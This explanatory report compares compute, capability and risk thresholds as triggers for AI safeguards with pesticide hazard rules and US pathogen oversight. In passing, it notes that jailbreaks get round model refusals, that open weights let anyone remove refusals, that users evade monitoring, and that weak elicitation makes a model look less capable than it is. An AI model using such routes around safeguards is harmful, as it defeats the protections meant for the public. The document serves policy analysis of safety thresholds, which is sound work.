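# Risk thresholds and capability thresholds as triggers for AI safeguards

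## What can set off a safeguard: computing power, capability or risk

Developers protect their most capable AI models with safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who may use a model, security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and sometimes a decision to withhold a model. Every safeguard costs money or makes the model less useful, so companies and lawmakers don't require all of them for every model. Instead, they write rules that require a safeguard once a model meets some condition, called a trigger. The usual triggers are the amount of computation used to train the model, a capability it has, and an estimate of the harm it may do. The same model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others.

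### One release, three triggers

Suppose a developer is about to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and its staff suspect that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The suspicion is hypothetical, but we can use the size of a real model. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's first open-weight model has 23.4 billion active parameters (the weights in use at any one moment) and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in its main training run.

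A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model below the threshold would not trigger the rule even if it were the best virology tutor in the world. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter per token. For the main training run of Reflection AI's model, that gives 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Reflection AI followed that run with four weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on about 10,500 chips. If those chips averaged around a tenth of their top speed, the total would exceed 10^25.

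A capability threshold is a predefined ability at which further safeguards become compulsory. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) proposes one with two conditions. A randomised trial must show that AI help enables an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to synthesise influenza virus, and a panel of experts must judge the attack plans that people make with AI help "satisfactory". If the developer runs both tests and the model meets both conditions, the further safeguards become compulsory. The threshold doesn't take into account how many people would want to carry out such an attack.

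Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, and a risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk above which an activity may not go ahead without further safeguards. Other industries commonly use such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites American aviation guidance under which a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. To apply such a limit to AI, a developer has to convert a trial result into an expected number of deaths.

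Righetti does that conversion. He estimates that if AI systems crossed the capability threshold and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance that a lone attacker starts an epidemic would rise from about 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. If the limit were 10,000 expected deaths a year, that estimate would exceed it. But six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model, and their median estimate for the same scenario was 8,000, which is below the limit. Both estimates have very wide ranges, with Righetti's running from 1,200 to 305,000. So the compute trigger would probably allow the release, the capability trigger would stop it, and the result of the risk trigger would depend on whose estimate the developer uses.

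### From computation to harm

Safeguards are meant to limit risk. Capability and training compute are proxies, measured in place of risk. Koessler and colleagues treat capability as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as a proxy for capability, so compute is two steps removed from risk.

Inferring a model's capability from compute relies on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more computation. But capability also depends on the quality of the data, the efficiency of the training method and the tools that a user later connects to the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that a compute limit can therefore miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large models that have only benign ones.

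More drops out between capability and risk. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one type of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

Here N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. Testing what a model can do mainly helps to estimate P. N depends on the number of attackers and their intent. Society's defences affect all three terms. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA lowers P, and stockpiling vaccines lowers h.

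Access is a further multiplier, which Anterola and colleagues set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the developer's own servers. It falls below 1 when only vetted customers have access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights, since anyone who holds the weights can copy the model, retrain it and remove its refusals. The form of release changes this multiplier but not the capability score. In the example above, the most important fact about the release may be that the weights will be open, which neither the compute count nor the laboratory trial reflects.

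Righetti's figures illustrate how much the capability result leaves out. Crossing the threshold raises the estimated number of people who could engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, about elevenfold, but the estimated chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people belong to groups whose members are less likely to try. Righetti puts the rate at 0.06 per million a year among science graduates, compared with 0.3 per million among people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Righetti doubled the graduates' rate from 0.03, judging that a better chance of success would tempt more people.

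Expected deaths also depend on the product of the two unknowns. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, but if the share who try also reaches one per million, expected deaths exceed 100,000. Testing the model cannot distinguish these two cases, because they differ only in how many people try. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect context such as the threat landscape.

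### Before or after safeguards, in total or added

People who argue about thresholds often misunderstand each other because they mean different quantities by "risk". For example, some may mean the risk before any safeguards, and others the risk that remains afterwards. Risk managers call the first inherent risk and the second residual risk.

A forecasting study shows how much the risk from the same AI capability can vary with safeguards. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked specialists and top forecasters how AI might change the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median estimate among 46 experts was a baseline risk of 0.3% a year,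 rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. With safeguards in place, the 1.25% estimate fell to 0.4%.

A risk limit of 1% a year would therefore block this model without safeguards and allow it with them. The underlying model crosses a capability threshold in both cases, and the developer must then apply the safeguards. The 0.4% figure also depends on a law, outside the developer's control, that makes DNA synthesis companies screen their customers and orders. It also assumes measures against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), which the study paired with closed weights, so the developer in the example, with its open weights, could not claim that figure.

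A limit can apply to total risk or to the risk that one model adds, which the literature calls marginal risk. The two are close for epidemics caused by lone attackers, where 12,000 of the 14,000 expected deaths are added. They are much further apart for cybercrime. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of roughly $500 billion in damage a year without AI, so a $1 billion limit on total damage would forbid every model, and only a limit on added damage would be useful. Where AI worsens an existing risk, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the added risk, provided the limit is set in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

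A limit on added risk depends on the baseline used to measure it. If each developer compares its model with those already on the market, total risk can rise without any model exceeding the limit. For example, if the limit were 0.2 percentage points of added yearly epidemic risk, ten successive releases that each added 0.1 points would all pass, but together they would raise the total from 0.15% to 1.15%. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline prevents it. OpenAI, for instance, defines its "High" biological threshold by comparison with the tools available in 2021.

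A threshold also differs from the test results that developers offer as evidence of whether a model has reached it. For example, a threshold might be that a model enables an additional 10% of graduates to make influenza, but a trial with a few dozen volunteers can only estimate that percentage. Anterola and colleagues give a cybersecurity example in which a model completes a simulated attack in two out of ten attempts. The observed success rate is 20%, but the statistical interval around it runs from about 3% to 56%. Results also depend on how much effort goes into the test. On the same simulated network, models made up to 59% more progress when testers let them generate 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A low score can therefore reflect either a weak model or too little elicitation, the evaluators' term for the effort to bring out a model's best performance.

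Evidence can also make a risk look greater than it is. Most participants in the forecasting study expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median expert had estimated that the risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% a year if this happened, five times the baseline. But the test consists of questions about experiments, and a high score does not show that a novice could carry one out with o3's help.

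### Firing too early and firing too late

Any trigger will sometimes set off safeguards for a model that would have done no harm (a false positive) and sometimes fail to set them off for one that does harm (a false negative). In practice, the trigger sets them off too early or too late.

If a threshold triggers safeguards too early, the developer faces delays, engineering work and lost sales, and users may lose legitimate help, as when a filter refuses a vaccine researcher's questions. If it triggers them too late, the harm falls mostly on people who never used the model and had no say in its release. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 added deaths a year, or about 1,000 expected deaths for each month without safeguards. If the model's weights are open, the developer cannot recall the copies, so adding safeguards later would not end the risk from them.

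A company that sets its own trigger directly bears the losses when a safeguard takes effect too early, but only a fraction of the harm when it takes effect too late. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the more legitimate party to set risk limits. They also advise a margin of safety that grows with the scale and irreversibility of the harm. The Dutch nuclear regulator explicitly includes such a margin by requiring that an accident that kills ten times as many people be a hundred times less likely.

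Lowering a threshold triggers more unnecessary safeguards, while raising it leaves more models without safeguards they need. Both errors are common when the threshold relies on a poor proxy for risk. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports one participant's warning that a compute threshold set too low brings too many models under scrutiny, and one set too high becomes "a decorative measure". Capability thresholds can trigger safeguards too early because the developers who set them tend to consider whether harm is possible but not how likely it is. They can also trigger safeguards too late if tests fail to reveal a model's full capabilities.

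### Four questions for any trigger

Whether a rule concerns a pesticide, a virus or a language model, it matters whether its trigger can be measured, whether it can be manipulated, whether its meaning is clear, and whether outsiders can check it. The 166 experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed in autumn 2024 had the same concerns. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The survey did not cover whether thresholds are a good tool, so the scores are best read as views on how to design them.

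Compute is relatively easy to measure, apart from accounting problems such as the reinforcement learning run above. The experts rated the problems with estimating risk and testing capabilities almost equally, although the usual argument for capability thresholds over risk thresholds is that abilities are easier to test than harm is to estimate. The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk scored 1.23 as a challenge, and the limitations of model evaluations scored 1.21. Private-sector participants agreed much less that the limitations of evaluations were a challenge (0.67) than other participants did (1.46).

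Developers can manipulate all three triggers: computing power by training a smaller model more efficiently, capability by testing a model half-heartedly, and risk by choosing convenient assumptions about how many people would attempt an attack. The possibility that companies will downplay risks to stay under a risk threshold scored 1.44, and Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, scored 1.20.

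A rule can name something measurable and still leave readers unsure what counts. Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns models that "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and Anterola and colleagues quote the company's April 2026 admission that it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the threshold. Even a numerical limit, such as 10,000 expected deaths a year, is unclear until someone specifies which causes of death count, over what period, and against which baseline.

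Outside verification drew the strongest agreement of all 98 statements, at 1.56. An outside verifier would need different things for each trigger. For compute, records of the training run might be enough. For capability, an independent tester needs access to the model and a standard test with a fixed budget. A risk estimate requires all of that and much more, including the data Anterola and colleagues list on how often false identities get past customer checks, how often users evade monitoring, and how well the developer guards the weights. The company holds those records, but Koessler and colleagues point out that governments have the intelligence on who might attack.

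## Pesticide rules in Europe and the United States: hazard against risk

Pesticide regulators have for decades faced the same choice between acting on what a substance can do and acting on an estimate of the harm it will do. In toxicology, hazard is a substance's inherent ability to cause harm, exposure is how much contact people have with it, and risk depends on both. A bottle of weedkiller is equally hazardous in a locked shed and on a kitchen table, but the risk is much higher on the table. The European Union refuses some pesticides because of their hazard, with narrow exceptions, while the United States estimates exposure before it decides.

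### The European cut-offs

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) sets the conditions for approving an active substance, the ingredient of a pesticide that acts on the pest. Many of these conditions rely on the EU's general system for classifying chemicals. Category 1A is for substances known to cause a type of harm in people, category 1B for those presumed to do so (mostly on evidence from animals), and category 2 for those suspected of it. The categories reflect the strength of the evidence, regardless of how small a dose causes harm.

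A substance fails if it belongs in category 1A or 1B as a mutagen (which causes heritable genetic damage), a carcinogen or a reproductive toxicant (which threatens fertility or the unborn child). It also fails if it may harm people by interfering with their hormones, which makes it an endocrine disruptor. Officials call these conditions cut-offs.

For carcinogens, reproductive toxicants and endocrine disruptors, the regulation makes an exception if human exposure is negligible. Farmers must use the product in "closed systems" or other conditions that exclude human contact, and residues in food must stay below a default limit, initially 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Approval under this exception lasts at most seven years, and national authorities must compare the product with its alternatives. The exception does not cover mutagens, or chemicals that last a long time in the environment and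 build up in living things. A separate exception allows approval for up to five years when farmers have no other way to control a serious danger to plant health, but it excludes several of the worst classes.

The meaning of "negligible" has been hard to settle. The European Commission's *Technical guidance* on negligible exposure (2015), a draft without official standing, advised that negligible does not mean zero. It also concluded that nobody can demonstrate a closed system over a product's whole life, because even in a high-tech greenhouse workers mix the chemical beforehand and walk back in afterwards. For exposure other than through food, the draft proposed an extra safety threshold but left its value as a placeholder, "XXX". As a further check, it suggested that exposure be at least 1,000 times smaller than the highest dose that did no harm in the study behind the classification. The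 campaign group PAN Europe (2021) was still publishing its position on the guidance six years later.

A substance that clears the cut-offs then goes through an ordinary risk assessment, with a safety margin of at least 100. The European system therefore has both a hazard trigger and a risk trigger, and a substance can be approved only if it sets off neither.

### The American procedure

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assesses every pesticide in four steps, which its *Assessing Health Risks from Pesticides* credits to the National Research Council. The agency identifies the harms a substance can cause, works out how they vary with the dose, estimates how much people take in, and combines the results into a statement of risk.

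For most harms, the second step produces a reference dose, an amount a person could take in every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. Toxicologists typically start with the highest dose that had no adverse effect in animals. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If estimated exposure is below the reference dose, the substance normally passes.

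Carcinogens often need a different calculation, because the agency may assume that no dose is entirely safe. In that case, it multiplies exposure by a measure of potency to get a lifetime probability of cancer. The limit is about one in a million, according to *The Nation's New Pesticide Law*, published by the campaign group EWG.

### One fungicide under both systems

Imagine a new fungicide that harms the fertility of rats, so that European authorities put it in category 1B for reproductive toxicity. The highest harmless dose in rats is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, which gives a reference dose of 0.1. Treated food carries residues of 0.2 milligrams per kilogram, and a 60-kilogram adult eats 300 grams of it a day:

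exposure = 0.2 × 0.3 ÷ 60 = 0.001 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day

That is 1% of the reference dose, so the fungicide easily passes the American test for food. American law also requires an extra tenfold margin for infants and children unless reliable data support a smaller one. With that margin, the figure would be 10%, which still passes easily.

The same fungicide fails in Europe because its residues are 20 times the default limit of 0.01 milligrams per kilogram. Exposure therefore does not count as negligible, even though people take in one ten-thousandth of the dose that was harmless in rats. If the authorities had put the fungicide in category 2, the cut-off would not apply, and they could approve it with exposure at 80% of the reference dose.

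Suppose the manufacturer changes the spraying schedule and cuts residues to 0.01. The fungicide now meets the condition for food, but regulators must also consider the people who spray it. If they absorb 0.02 milligrams per kilogram a day, the margin is 500, which is too small under the Commission's draft. Sealed tractor cabs that cut the dose to 0.005 would raise the margin to 2,000. The EPA usually looks for a margin of about 100 for workers, so it would accept either margin.

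The American test is not always more lenient than the European one. If the fungicide were a carcinogen with no safe dose and a potency of 0.01 per unit of daily exposure, the original residues would give a lifetime cancer risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or ten in a million. That is ten times the usual American limit, and both systems would reject the fungicide.

### The Delaney Clause

The United States once had a hazard trigger stricter than Europe's. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney clause, named after James Delaney, the congressman who proposed it. The clause barred regulators from approving any food additive "found to induce cancer" in people or animals, whatever the dose. It applied to pesticides only in processed foods where processing had concentrated the residues. For other foods, regulators weighed a pesticide's risks against its benefits, so a residue could be legal on a tomato but illegal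 in tomato paste.

The clause became stricter over time without any change in its wording. Chemists in the 1950s generally measured residues in parts per million, and by the 1980s they could measure parts per billion. A carcinogenic residue of five parts per billion would have escaped notice in 1958 but could make a food illegal a generation later, although the risk to anyone who ate it hadn't changed.

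The clause could also block a new pesticide with a tiny cancer risk, leaving farmers with older, more dangerous ones that regulators had approved before anyone tested them properly. A National Research Council committee called this the Delaney Paradox in 1987. In 1988 the EPA tried to exempt pesticides with insignificant cancer risks, but a federal appeals court overturned that policy in 1992 because the plain meaning of the clause did not allow it.

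Congress resolved the matter with the Food Quality Protection Act, which EPA says passed unanimously in 1996. The Act exempted pesticide residues from the clause and required "a reasonable certainty of no harm" instead. This was already the standard for residues that did not cause cancer, according to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*. The new test applies to both raw and processed food. Under the Act, the agency must also consider exposure through drinking water and other sources outside work, as well as the effects of other pesticides that do harm in the same way, according to EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*.

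The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* (1998) reports that the legislation had support from growers, food processors and chemical suppliers as well as environmental and consumer groups. Industry no longer faced a ban on pesticide traces, and the other groups gained a health standard for raw foods, for which regulators had previously weighed risk against benefit.

Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, disputes that the clause had been absolute, arguing that it had in effect let the EPA set limits for cancer-causing pesticides all along. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes tumours in male rats through a hormonal process specific to rats. The agency said the evidence did not show a danger to people.

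### Glyphosate

Glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, is the best-known case of experts appearing to contradict each other about a pesticide. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". That November the European Food Safety Authority found it unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. In 2016 a joint panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency judged that glyphosate in the diet was unlikely to cause cancer, and the EPA reached a similar view.

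IARC and the joint panel reached different conclusions partly because they answered different questions. IARC assesses whether a substance can cause cancer at some dose, and how strong the evidence is. It puts red meat in the same group as glyphosate. The joint panel assessed whether people would get cancer from the amounts of glyphosate in their food, so both conclusions can be true. The US National Pesticide Information Center (NPIC) warns that assessments of hazard alone and assessments that include exposure can be "like apples and oranges".

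But the European authority also assessed hazard, and it still disagreed with IARC. The two bodies used different evidence. IARC relied on public studies and included tests of commercial weedkillers, which contain chemicals besides glyphosate. The European authority concentrated on glyphosate itself and gave weight to manufacturers' unpublished studies.

This disagreement mattered a great deal under the European rules. The cut-off depends on the EU's own classification, not IARC's, and in 2017 and 2022 the European Chemicals Agency advised against classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. If the agency had put it in category 1B, approval would have required negligible exposure, which is hardly possible for a chemical that farmers spray across open fields. The hazard trigger spared officials an argument about exposure, but the argument about classification was just as fierce.

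The EU renewed glyphosate's approval in 2023 for ten years. In the United States, a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's health finding in 2022, holding that the evidence did not support it, and the agency is still working on a replacement. Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, expects the updated assessment early in 2027. In September 2026 the EPA agreed to share research with the Department of Health and Human Services, but the EPA will still make the decision (Martin, 2026, *EPA and HHS Expand Scientific Review of Glyphosate*). Its conclusion carries more weight since June 2026, when the Supreme Court sided with Roundup's maker and blocked thousands of lawsuits claiming the company failed to warn of cancer (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*).

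### What hazard triggers gain and lose

Hazard triggers have a mixed record on speed at best, although supporters expect them to be faster because regulators can skip the exposure assessment. The 2009 regulation told the Commission to draft criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors by December 2013, but it adopted them only in 2018. Member states banned buprofezin, an endocrine disruptor, only in September 2026, after more than a year of standstill in their meetings on pesticides, according to PAN Europe's *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026). Red No. 3 stayed in American food for 35 years after regulators banned it from cosmetics over the same rat tumours. Risk assessment has no better record on speed. The EPA, for example, opened its current review of glyphosate in 2009.

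The argument about data is stronger, because exposure estimates depend on how people behave, and often nobody has checked. The Commission's draft guidance lists 18 measures for protecting the people who mix and spray pesticides, such as sealed cabs and ventilation, and records that no accepted data exist for ten of them. It adds that protective equipment and training vary between countries. Meadows (1996) quotes a summary of a National Academy of Sciences study that found "a virtual nightmare of inadequate data" on pesticides and cancer.

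An applicant also has some control over which exposure the regulators assess. For European approval, it needs to show only that one representative use of one product is safe in one member state. A hazard classification is harder to influence that way, but regulators still rely on industry data for it, because manufacturers supply most of the toxicity studies too.

The other main argument is precaution. If a substance may cause cancer or damage unborn children, and the exposure estimate could be wrong, it is safer to refuse it. But regulators then also refuse uses with very little risk, like that of the invented fungicide. ACSH (2012), an American advocacy group, raises this objection to the Delaney Clause, calling its consequences costly and its double standard scientifically indefensible.

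Farmers who lose one pesticide usually turn to another, which may be worse. When an authority wants to withdraw a product in favour of an alternative, European law requires it to show that the alternative has a significantly lower risk. The cut-offs include no such check, so a substance that fails goes off the market whatever replaces it, unless it qualifies for an exception.

European lawmakers are now debating how often to reassess approved substances. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would remove the time limit from most approvals, but not from those granted under the exceptions. The Commission argues that national authorities miss most of their deadlines, and that routine renewals take up staff time that could go to assessing newer and probably safer products. The national governments prefer limits of 15 years for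 a first approval and 25 for later ones, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026).

In September 2026, 573 researchers and experts asked the European Parliament to pause until the effects had been independently assessed. They cited the food safety authority's statement that a modest increase in its resources could clear the backlog much faster, according to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026). Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026) reports that Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027. Either plan would keep the cut-offs, but a cut-off does not protect anyone from a newly discovered hazard until a regulator re-examines the substance.

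### How far the comparison extends to AI

A model's capability resembles a hazard because it is a power to do harm whether or not anyone uses it, and deployment resembles exposure because it determines who can reach that power. Ziosi and colleagues object that capability thresholds neglect the threat landscape, which is similar to the toxicologist's objection to hazard cut-offs. But most capability thresholds are milder than a cut-off, because a developer whose model crosses one can usually still release it with safeguards, much as a manufacturer can keep a hazardous pesticide on sale by reducing people's exposure to it. The Commission's doubts about closed systems also apply to AI. A model on the developer's own servers is fairly well contained, but users find jailbreaks and thieves may steal the weights.

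AI has no obvious equivalent of a reference dose. Toxicologists can look for a daily amount of a chemical that harms almost nobody, then check that people stay below it. If a model can help make biological weapons, millions of people may use it harmlessly while one uses it to cause an epidemic. Average use is a poor measure of that risk, and the dangerous user is the one trying hardest to get past the safeguards.

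Unlike a molecule's hazard, a model's capability can also change after testing, when someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on new material) or connects it to new tools. Pesticide law deals with a partly similar problem. The EU approves the active substance, and national authorities then assess each product that contains it, because the other ingredients can make a product more toxic. A regulator could likewise assess a model together with its tools, but anyone who has the weights can build a new combination afterwards.

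More thorough elicitation can push an unchanged model over a capability threshold, much as finer instruments undid the Delaney Clause by finding residues that had always been there. Those residues were often too small to matter, but a determined attacker might also bring out an ability that testers found only with more effort.

Pesticides and AI models differ most in what can be done after a mistake. When the EU withdraws a pesticide, sales stop within six months and farmers have at most another year to use up their stocks. The Commission wants to allow three years in total. A developer can shut off a model on its own servers much faster, but it can't recall open weights once they are released.

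Open weights most closely resemble one category in the European rules, very persistent chemicals that build up in living things. Regulators can't approve these chemicals however small the planned exposure, which would be a poor guide to where they end up. Copied weights don't break down at all, so the comparison favours a strict capability trigger for open release, with no exception for low expected use. It leaves more room for exposure estimates where the developer can still cut off access.

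## Pathogen lists and definitions of dangerous research

Pesticide regulators judge chemicals that already exist, but rules for biological research also have to cover organisms that nobody has named or tested, because biologists can make new viruses. American rules have used three kinds of trigger: a list of named organisms, a grade for how dangerous an organism is, and a definition of the properties that make an experiment dangerous.

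### The Select Agent list

The US Select Agent list names viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health, such as the Ebola virus and the influenza strain behind the 1918 pandemic. A laboratory that wants to hold, use or transfer one must register with the government, write safety and security plans, and accept inspections. Its researchers must pass background checks. Private laboratories must also comply, which is unusual. The United States has no overarching, enforceable law on laboratory safety, and the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) describes the Select Agent programme as a partial exception.

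The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides which human pathogens belong on the list. It considers how badly an organism harms people, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments or vaccines exist, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A laboratory then only needs to know which organisms it holds to tell whether any are listed. The list can distinguish between closely related strains. When GAO reported, it included the Congo Basin strain of mpox, which kills about 10% of patients, but not the milder strain behind the 2022 outbreak.

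The list did not include SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. Although the virus was known to be dangerous, CDC officials told GAO that listing it would have slowed the response to the pandemic. Testing laboratories would have had to report every sample in which they found it, and only registered laboratories with vetted staff could have manipulated it to develop treatments. The law allows emergency exemptions, but for at most 60 days.

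Lists can also miss new organisms. In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the programme that scientists there planned work that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. That November, CDC listed hybrids that combine SARS-CoV-2 with genetic material from the original SARS virus. Less than a year later, Boston University researchers posted results from a hybrid of two SARS-CoV-2 strains. The list did not cover this hybrid because it contained nothing from the original SARS virus. Lists of dangerous DNA sequences have the same weakness. Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that software for screening DNA orders could miss some harmful proteins that AI had redesigned.

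### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, sorts organisms into four risk groups. Organisms in group 1 don't cause disease in healthy adults. Those in group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable. Those in groups 3 and 4 cause serious or lethal disease. Treatments are often available for group 3 but usually not for group 4. NIH describes this as a classification by hazard. The groups mainly reflect how severe the disease is, whereas the European categories for chemicals reflect the strength of the evidence.

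Biosafety levels, also numbered 1 to 4, describe the laboratory and its working practices. Level 1 is close to an ordinary teaching laboratory, while at level 4 staff work in air-supplied suits or with sealed cabinets. The level required depends on the procedure as well as the organism's risk group, so an organism in risk group 3 does not always need a level 3 laboratory. Before choosing a level, the laboratory must assess how much of the organism staff will handle, whether the work could release it into the air, and how experienced the staff are.

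HIV, for example, is in risk group 3. Hospital laboratories routinely test patients' blood for it at level 2, because the samples are small and the virus doesn't spread through the air. A laboratory that grows HIV in large, concentrated amounts needs level 3. The risk group is a starting point that anyone can look up, and the assessment adjusts it for exposure, so the system combines a hazard trigger with a judgement of risk. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that federal health agencies generally review pathogen research this way. They consider the dangers of the organism and the experiment, then check whether the precautions are adequate.

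This system is weak because the institution that wants to do the work also makes the assessment. That mattered more under the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), which used risk groups to decide which organisms needed extra oversight. One part of the policy covered all select agents, everything in risk group 4 and most of group 3. If a new organism had no risk group or recommended biosafety level, the institution had to choose a level based on the proposed experiment. The organism came under that part of the policy if the institution chose level 3 or 4, but not if it chose level 2.

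### From one influenza virus to a general definition

In 2011 two research teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, revealed that they had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. H5N1 sometimes infects people but doesn't pass easily between them. Supporters said the work would show which natural mutations to watch for, while critics feared an accident or misuse of the methods. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, first asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details. It changed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012.

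The Select Agent list already included highly dangerous bird flu viruses, but it mainly controls who can possess a virus, and this dispute was about the traits researchers had given one. The health department responded with a special review for proposals that might produce H5N1 viruses able to spread between mammals through respiratory droplets, so the trigger now depended on both the virus and how it might spread.

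In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the government paused funding for a wider set of experiments, those expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. NIH identified 21 affected projects. In 2016 the biosecurity board recommended dropping the virus names and requiring extra review for any experiment of this kind that could produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent, meaning very likely to cause serious disease.

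The health department adopted this approach in 2017 and lifted the pause. *Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight Framework*, a summary by the department's preparedness agency (ASPR), explains the new trigger. Funding agencies had to refer proposals "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause widespread serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if it resulted from making a pathogen more transmissible or virulent. Viruses found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

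### Four projects in seven years

Only four projects reached the department's reviewers, all through NIH. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* reports that the reviewers approved two in 2018, both on bird flu, with changes to reduce the risks, and rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two, from 2019 and 2024. According to GAO, however, the reviewers found the 2019 project acceptable with extra precautions, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to other methods.

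During roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the select agents covered by an older policy on dual-use research (legitimate work that someone could misuse). Researchers can study a listed organism without enhancing it, so these figures don't show that NIH overlooked hundreds of dangerous experiments. But the reviewers could consider only what funding agencies sent them, so four referrals could mean either that such experiments were rare or that the agencies missed some.

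In one disputed decision, NIH concluded that the framework did not apply to a grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation that studied bat coronaviruses. Its reasons were that nobody had shown that the new bat viruses infected people, and that it did not expect the experiments to make them more dangerous to humans. Researchers had already found in 2013 that one bat coronavirus could infect human cells in a laboratory, but infection of cells is weak evidence about whether a virus would spread between people. Critics argue that the department's panel should have reviewed experiments on SARS-like viruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to Reason (2025).

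GAO criticised the framework for not explaining "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean "more likely than not" to some readers and "certain" to others. NIH officials said the criteria were clear, but the NIH institute that had made every referral had told staff in its own guidance to include doubtful cases. GAO also objected that the department did not disclose its reviewers' qualifications. Officials replied that staff had faced threats over their perceived involvement in this kind of research. By December 2025 the department had not carried out GAO's recommendations on either point.

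The biosecurity board thought the definition was also too narrow. In January 2023 it voted to extend the definition to any moderately or highly transmissible or virulent pathogen, according to Awesome Capital's *Plan for More Oversight of Pathogen-Related Research Passes Hurdle* (2023). The change matters because a virus can cause a disaster without being especially deadly. A virus that killed one in 200 people it infected might not count as highly virulent, but it would kill a million people if it infected 200 million.

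### Why reviewers disagree about what to anticipate

The May 2024 policy addressed both criticisms. Its definition included pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe disease", whatever organism the researchers started from. It also defined an outcome as reasonably anticipated if relevant experts would generally "expect this outcome to occur with a non-trivial likelihood". The experts didn't need high confidence, but the policy excluded outcomes that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

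This ruled out reading the phrase as "certain" or "more likely than not", but two competent reviewers could still disagree. Suppose a team wants to study 50 variants of a bird flu virus, and each has a 1% chance of spreading more easily between ferrets. A reviewer who considers each variant separately might call that outcome highly unlikely. Another might consider the whole project and, assuming the chances are independent, calculate the probability that at least one variant spreads more easily:

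1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

The result is 39%, which is hardly trivial. The policy asked about research and experiments without specifying which calculation to use.
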